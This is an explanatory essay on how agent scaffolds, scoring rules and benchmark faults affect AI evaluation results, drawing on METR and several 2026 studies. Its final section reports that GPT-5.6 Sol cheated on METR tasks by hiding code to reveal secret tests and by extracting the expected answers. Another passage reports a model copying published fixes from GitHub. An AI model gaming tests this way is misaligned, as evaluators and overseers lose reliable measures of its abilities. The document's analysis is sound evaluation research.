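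An early experiment by METR, published in 2024, suggested that training mattered much more than scaffolds. METR assembled 195 moderately easy tasks in coding, web research, estimation and similar skills, and ran successive versions of GPT-4 on them in a basic scaffold that offered only a command line and Python. GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, and the June 2023 version completed 30%. METR then kept that version and changed the scaffold. It adopted OpenAI's format for tool calls and added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. It also had the model propose eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. These changes raised the pass rate only to 38%. The gain was not statistically significant, as both figures had a margin of six points.

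The 5% figure is probably too low, since METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. But the experiment gives little support to the idea that a clever scaffold can greatly improve a well-trained model's performance. It does show that a poor scaffold can hurt performance. With the same model, two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one. The ReAct version performed very poorly until METR changed how it handled long outputs and commands that ran too long.

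Later in 2024 METR tested o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering, and found a larger effect. METR had six days with this version, after about a week with an earlier one. The o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the model used tools badly in METR's basic scaffold and scored below existing public models, but seemed better than them at planning, giving advice and writing code in a single step. METR therefore built a scaffold that had the o1 models advise other models and selected among several options at each step. The resulting agents performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best public model, did in the basic scaffold.

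An evaluator who stopped at the basic scaffold would have concluded that o1-preview was a weaker agent than its predecessors. The changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so the gain came largely from the fit between o1-preview and the new scaffold. It is less clear how much o1-preview itself contributed, since the adapted agent also used other models. METR thought the result was still too low, because few of the remaining failures seemed to reflect fundamental limits of the model.

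In February 2026 a researcher at METR tested whether AI developers' own products would do better than METR's general scaffolds. The researcher ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared their time horizons with METR's earlier results for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Triframe, which METR first developed for o1-preview, is more elaborate than the ReAct loop. One copy of the model gives advice before each step, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals.

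METR judged the differences using the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples at random from the existing results, so that some results appear more than once and others drop out. It recalculated both horizons for each sample and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so the evidence leans towards Triframe, but significance in a conventional two-sided test would require a figure below 2.5% or above 97.5%. These percentages show how consistently one scaffold leads, not by how much. Because time horizons are so imprecise, either product could still be moderately better or worse than the scaffold it was compared with.

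The researcher gave the products a reasonable chance. Where they did much worse than METR's scaffolds, the researcher read the transcripts and fixed technical faults, such as a scoring program that rejected right answers because of an extra space. Claude Code also got a second run with four times as many tokens, which barely changed its preliminary result. GPT-5 in Codex still often ended by offering further help, even though there was no user, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed a poor plan to the last item on its list. The researcher thinks better prompts could help moderately, and that GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model specialised for coding, might suit Codex better than GPT-5 does. METR had also tried developers' products with three other models since April 2025 and seen no major improvement.

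These results count against the view that only a developer's own scaffold can bring out what its model can do. They are weaker evidence that scaffolds don't matter, because each product was compared with the general scaffold that seemed to suit its model better. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, and GPT-5 did the reverse. If Opus 4.5 does about as well in a plain loop as in Claude Code, its 35.6-point deficit in CORE-Agent on CORE-Bench probably comes more from faults in CORE-Agent than from special tuning for Claude Code, though this inference is tentative because the tasks differ.

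### Scores that developers publish

Developers also fit scaffolds to their models. For its risk tests of o1, OpenAI used custom training, scaffolds and prompts where they seemed relevant. In a product announcement, a fitted scaffold also has the advantage of showing the model as customers will use it, but readers may not be able to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model completed computer tasks on the Mind2Web benchmark 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the existing product. The figure combines the effects of the new model and an update to the Codex scaffold that OpenAI made at the same time.

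OpenAI published two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol. R&D World reports that the model scored 88.8% by itself and 91.9% in "ultra mode", which hands parts of the work to subagents. GPT-5.5 had scored 88.0%. The new model therefore added 0.8 points and the new mode added another 3.1, but a reader who saw only the highest score for each model would have attributed all 3.9 points to the new model.

Outside tests can produce lower scores than a developer reports, even when they use the developer's own scaffold. The Terminal-Bench team tested GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex CLI and got a score 4.8 points below OpenAI's published one, though OpenAI may have used a different scaffold.

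Companies that build on other developers' models sometimes report larger gains. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* describes a study of Leni, an agent system for businesses. The full system beat its underlying model by 11 points on a spreadsheet benchmark and by about 15 on GAIA, a test for general assistants. The study compared Leni with the underlying model, so a good general scaffold might have achieved part of the gain.

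### Tuning to the test, unequal effort and lower bounds

An evaluator who keeps adjusting a scaffold may fit it to the test, which is one of Epoch AI's reasons for preferring a shared scaffold. METR guards against this mainly with a separate test set. It also treats a much higher score on the development set than on the test set as a warning, and suggests running a less adapted agent to check whether the tuning has hurt performance.

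Using separate development and test sets also prevents a bias that arises even without tuning. Suppose five scaffolds are equally good for a model and each measured score has a standard error of three points. The highest of the five scores will, by chance, be about 3.5 points too high on average. An evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the scaffold on the development set and reporting its score on the test set. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer took this precaution before publishing a score.

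METR's guidelines leave a gap here because they allow repairs after evaluators have seen the test runs. They also deliberately make it easier to rerun or excuse a failure, which evaluators need only judge spurious, than to alter a task that seems too easy, which requires clearer evidence such as a definite bug. This makes sense in a risk assessment, where missing a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating one, but in a ranking it favours the model whose failures evaluators most readily judge spurious.

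It is also hard for evaluators to put equal effort into fitting a scaffold to each model. METR acknowledged that it had developed its 2024 techniques mostly on GPT-4 and then transferred them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it may have overstated the gap between the two. A company that tests a competitor's model has even less reason to look for the scaffold that best suits that model. Unequal effort matters less in a risk assessment, because evaluators compare each model with a fixed threshold and only need to try hard enough on each. For a ranking, they could give every model the same staff time and computing power, though a week's work may achieve more with a familiar model than with a new one.

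Fitted results are also harder to reproduce. Another team would need the exact scaffold, a list of every repair and the reasons for calling a failure spurious. In its guidelines, METR asks for a written explanation of each failed run, which a third party can check against the transcript. But METR also uses private tasks, which outsiders cannot simply rerun.

Even a thorough search gives only a lower bound on C(M), because an untried scaffold may be better. METR acknowledges that a team testing a hundred strategies might, within a week, find one that brings large gains, so it recommends adding a safety margin to the measured score. Another safeguard is to give evaluators more access than ordinary users have. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual restrictions. METR also suggests testing the whole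 procedure on a model trained to hide its abilities unless given a password, to see whether elicitation recovers them.

A safety margin can make a lower bound useful for judging risk, but it doesn't make the bound enough to rank two models. Suppose the best efforts so far give 60% for M₁ and 55% for M₂. Leaving aside measurement error, C(M₁) is at least 60% and C(M₂) is at least 55%. Both bounds would still hold if M₂ could reach 70% in a scaffold that nobody has built yet.

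## What controlled tests show about models and scaffolds

The choice between shared and fitted scaffolds matters most if changing the scaffold affects scores as much as changing the model does, or if it changes how the models rank. Leaderboards are poor evidence of this because developers decide which pairings of model and scaffold to submit. In 2026, several research groups ran each of their models in each of their scaffolds on the same tasks and got very different results.

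### A grid of three models and three scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues argue that the scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models on long tasks. In their experiment, published in May 2026, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 attempted 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice in each of three scaffolds. The minimal scaffold keeps the whole history, passes on raw error messages and never retries a failed tool call. The improved scaffold summarises old steps, retrieves relevant ones and retries failed calls. The full scaffold also checks the model's work at each step and can return to an earlier state when the model gets stuck in a loop.

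| Pass rate (%) | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. With the model fixed, the variance across scaffolds averages 18.48. With the scaffold fixed, the variance across models averages 2.37. The first figure is 7.8 times the second, but both include the interaction. To separate the parts, write each score as a sum:

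B(M, H) = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction

GPT-5.4's score of 55.0 in the minimal scaffold is the overall average of 58.1, plus 0.9 for the model, minus 4.9 for the scaffold, plus 0.9 for the interaction, which is how much better the pairing does than the model and scaffold effects predict. Zhang and colleagues don't publish each factor's share of the variance, but calculating the shares from their nine scores gives about 3% for the model, 88% for the scaffold and 9% for the interaction.

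They also checked whether each pair of models changed order between each pair of scaffolds, and found reversals in six of nine comparisons. Six is the maximum, because any two models can reverse between at most two of the three pairs of scaffolds. Even if all three models were equally good and chance alone ordered them in each scaffold, six reversals would still occur about 47% of the time. Three of the six reversals depend on a lead of half a point.

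Zhang and colleagues picked three models whose scores on a public coding leaderboard lay within 0.8 points of one another, so the models were bound to perform similarly. They limit their thesis to comparable models and say that the ratio of 7.8 isn't universal. The ratio depends heavily on which models are chosen. Adding a fourth model that scored 20 points above the average in every scaffold would raise the model's share of the variance from 3% to 81%, with no change to the scaffolds.

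The ratio also depends on which scaffolds are compared. Few people would deploy an agent as bare as the minimal one, and excluding it lowers the ratio from 7.8 to 3.3, which still favours the scaffold.

The two runs of each model-scaffold pairing differed by at most one task, so most of the uncertainty comes from having only 100 tasks. If two models get different results on 20 of them, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The largest gap between models in any of the three scaffolds is 5 points. Moving from the minimal to the full scaffold made a larger difference, raising all three models' scores by 8.5 to 13 points. The grid is therefore good evidence that a minimal scaffold lowers scores, but very weak evidence about how these models rank.

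### Production scaffolds, with reruns

In a second experiment, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (October 2026), Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, which people use in their work. They also reran many model-scaffold pairings unchanged to see how much scores vary by chance. They cut off internet access after finding that 71% of early attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix.

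All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which annotators thought would take a person more than an hour. The table shows the average of each pairing's runs.

| Pass rate on the 45 hardest tasks (%) | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23 | 31 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44 | 39 | 35 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46 | 42 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49 | 49 | 42 |
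| HY4-Preview | 52 | 56 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52 | 46 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81 | 82 | 84 |

No scaffold is consistently best, while the models' results range from 10 to 38 tasks passed in a single run. Claude Opus 5.5 scores at least 24 points higher than every other model in all three scaffolds. HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash have the same average score, but HY4-Preview leads by 10 points in mini-SWE-agent and trails by 10 in OpenCode.

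Liu and Han then counted how many tasks changed from pass to fail, or the reverse, between two runs. At the median, a rerun changed 13% of the hard tasks, a new scaffold also changed 13%, and a new model changed 26%. Scaffolds could still affect scores, because this count ignores the direction of the changes. Six changes (13% of the tasks) would move a score by 13 points if they all went the same way, but not at all if they cancelled out. However, the changes showed no stable pattern. For the two Qwen models, on tasks where one scaffold passed and the other failed in both rounds of runs, the same scaffold passed both times on five tasks and a different one passed each time on seven.

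With only 45 tasks, even a true difference of 13 points would reach statistical significance only about half the time. Four of the models therefore also attempted the remaining 447 tasks, where a difference of 5 points would be detected four times in five. On those tasks, eight of the twelve differences between scaffolds were within 5 points, even allowing for statistical error. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart.

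The exceptions are large, and they show that a scaffold's advantage with one model or set of tasks doesn't reliably predict its advantage with another. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on the larger set. One likely reason is that OpenCode doesn't ask a model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. This ended 34 of Qwen's attempts in OpenCode, 33 of which failed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but less than 2 points higher on the rest.

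### The other experiments on a common scale

SWE-Bench Pro is a successor to SWE-bench with longer tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired it and ran three models in three scaffolds on the resulting 642 tasks. The paper attributes 2.7% of the variance in individual pass-or-fail results to the model, 0.3% to the scaffold, 32% to the task and 65% to variation from run to run. Much of the variation from tasks and runs averages out in an overall score, so the model and scaffold account for more of the variance in the nine overall pass rates, 80% and 9% respectively, when it is split in the same way as for the scores from Zhang and colleagues.

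*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 work tasks, such as cleaning sales data, with partial credit and one run per pairing. Nine of the models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in their best scaffold than in their worst. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, another open-source scaffold. The table puts all four experiments on one scale, with shares calculated from their published scores.

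| Experiment | Best model's average minus worst's | Model | Scaffold | Interaction, including noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.8 points | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Dan and colleagues | 8.5 points | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Yao and colleagues | 17.9 points | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Liu and Han, hard tasks | 56.2 points | 96% | under 1% | 4% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how far apart the models are in ability. The results of Yao and colleagues are an exception because one model, Qwen3.8-27B, had trouble with two scaffolds. Excluding it raises the share attributed to the choice of model from 51% to 71%. The data from Dan and colleagues also show that rankings are fragile between closely matched models. Kimi K3 beats GLM-5.3 in two scaffolds and loses in the third, never by more than 2 points, while the weaker Inkling comes last in all three.

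Liu and Han cite a similar result from *Agents' Last Exam*, a 2026 benchmark by Sun and colleagues. Scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the model fixed, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the scaffold fixed. Testing more models than scaffolds tends to widen the range for models, but that explains only part of the difference.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Just a Wrapper?*, a reanalysis of the HAL data. After controlling for cost and benchmark, they found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, only about 58% of model pairs kept their order when the scaffold changed, compared with the 50% expected by chance. But HAL ran most scaffolds on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the benchmark, and the usual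 comparison was with a single generalist scaffold that may be weak. Controlling for cost could also hide part of the models' effect, since better models tend to be more expensive.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, used Inspect to test five models in three scaffolds. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 56% on the harder questions in a ReAct loop and 84% in a scaffold with separate planning, acting and reviewing roles. These scores exclude runs that failed because of an error in Anthropic's interface. Counting those runs as failures narrows the gap from 28 points to 14. Neither figure is ideal, because the excluded runs may have been unusually hard, while including them counts an interface fault against the scaffold.

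The ReAct agent also had different tools. It had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. The other two scaffolds shared one set of tools, and Starace's statistical model estimates nearly the same gain for Opus from each, so the tools may account for much of the gain. The interaction was significant no matter how Starace treated the failed runs. Separate roles clearly helped the Claude models on harder questions, but not Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5.

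### Scaffold quality, tasks and limits

A simple fault in a scaffold can lower a model's score by many points. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Differences between well-made scaffolds are usually much smaller, as METR also found with Claude Code and Codex.

Tight limits can magnify a scaffold's effect. Zhang and colleagues stopped agents after 50 steps and limited each reply to 4,096 tokens. On the hard tasks in Liu and Han's experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took about 104 steps in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.4 scored only 63.5% even in Zhang and colleagues' full scaffold. Liu and Han's weakest model, the small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored 63% to 68% in production scaffolds on nearly the whole benchmark. The task samples differ, but if GPT-5.4 is the better model, all three of Zhang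 and colleagues' scaffolds limited its performance.

The effect of a scaffold also depends on the task. Hu and colleagues found that OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent on SWE-Bench Pro shrank from about 6 points with an older Qwen model to 2.7 with the newest. On ProgramBench, where the agent writes a whole program from scratch, OpenCode led by 8.8 points with the newest Qwen model, but weaker models didn't benefit consistently. Claude Code and OpenCode were within a point of each other. A strong model seems to need only a command line and a simple loop to repair a bug, but it seems to do better with a fuller scaffold on a much larger job.

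Chance alone can produce differences of several points. According to Liu and Han, Bjarnason and colleagues ran individual pairings of model and scaffold ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, and each pairing's scores spread by 2.2 to 6.0 points. In one of Liu and Han's own runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by a statistically significant 3.4 points, but over two runs the gap was 1.8 points and not significant. Most of the other experiments ran each pairing only once, so some of the apparent interactions between model and scaffold are probably noise.

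Scaffolds have a clearer effect on cost than on pass rates. Vats and Golev ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 terminal tasks and found a 40-fold range in tokens per solved task, but only the largest difference in pass rates was distinguishable from zero. In Liu and Han's experiment, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent, because it took more steps there and the history kept growing.

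### The call for disclosure

Zhang and colleagues want every published score to come with a "harness card" that lists the agent's time and step limits, tools, context management, retry rules, logs, output checks and permissions. To compare models, they say evaluators can either run all the models in one disclosed scaffold, or run at least two models in at least two scaffolds and report the interaction between model and scaffold and any ranking reversals. This need not be expensive, since they estimate that their own grid cost about $216.

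One bad pairing, such as Qwen3.8-27B in Goose, is enough to mislead a reader who doesn't know which scaffold produced the score, so the case for disclosure doesn't depend on the ratio of 7.8. But readers can't tell from a card that lists a limit on reply length whether the limit will lower one model's score and not another's. Evaluators can find such differences with a grid, but only if they also rerun each pairing, because otherwise they can't tell an interaction from chance.

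### Faults that a perfect scaffold would leave in place

A benchmark can also give wrong results because its tasks or its grading are broken. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to find such faults. It covers whether an agent needs the ability a task is meant to test in order to succeed, and whether a passing grade means that the agent succeeded. Of the ten popular benchmarks they applied it to, seven had problems with the tasks and seven had problems with the grading.

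Some of these faults are severe. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, includes airline requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of the jobs. Weak tests on KernelBench, which asks for fast code for graphics chips, inflated scores by 31 points. Running every model in the same scaffold wouldn't correct these faults. They can also change the ranking, because a model that often gives up gains more from τ-bench's fault than one that keeps trying.

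Dan and colleagues had to repair or remove 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. In one, the agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test required the name "Sample" without the ".app" ending, but the instructions omitted this requirement, so reasonable solutions failed. Other faults raised scores. One leading model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those tasks when it could no longer reach the site.

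METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a scoring rule can matter when the model and scaffold stay the same. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In some attempts, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

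| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR thinks that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another scaffold might have produced a different range. It considers none of the three figures robust. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.
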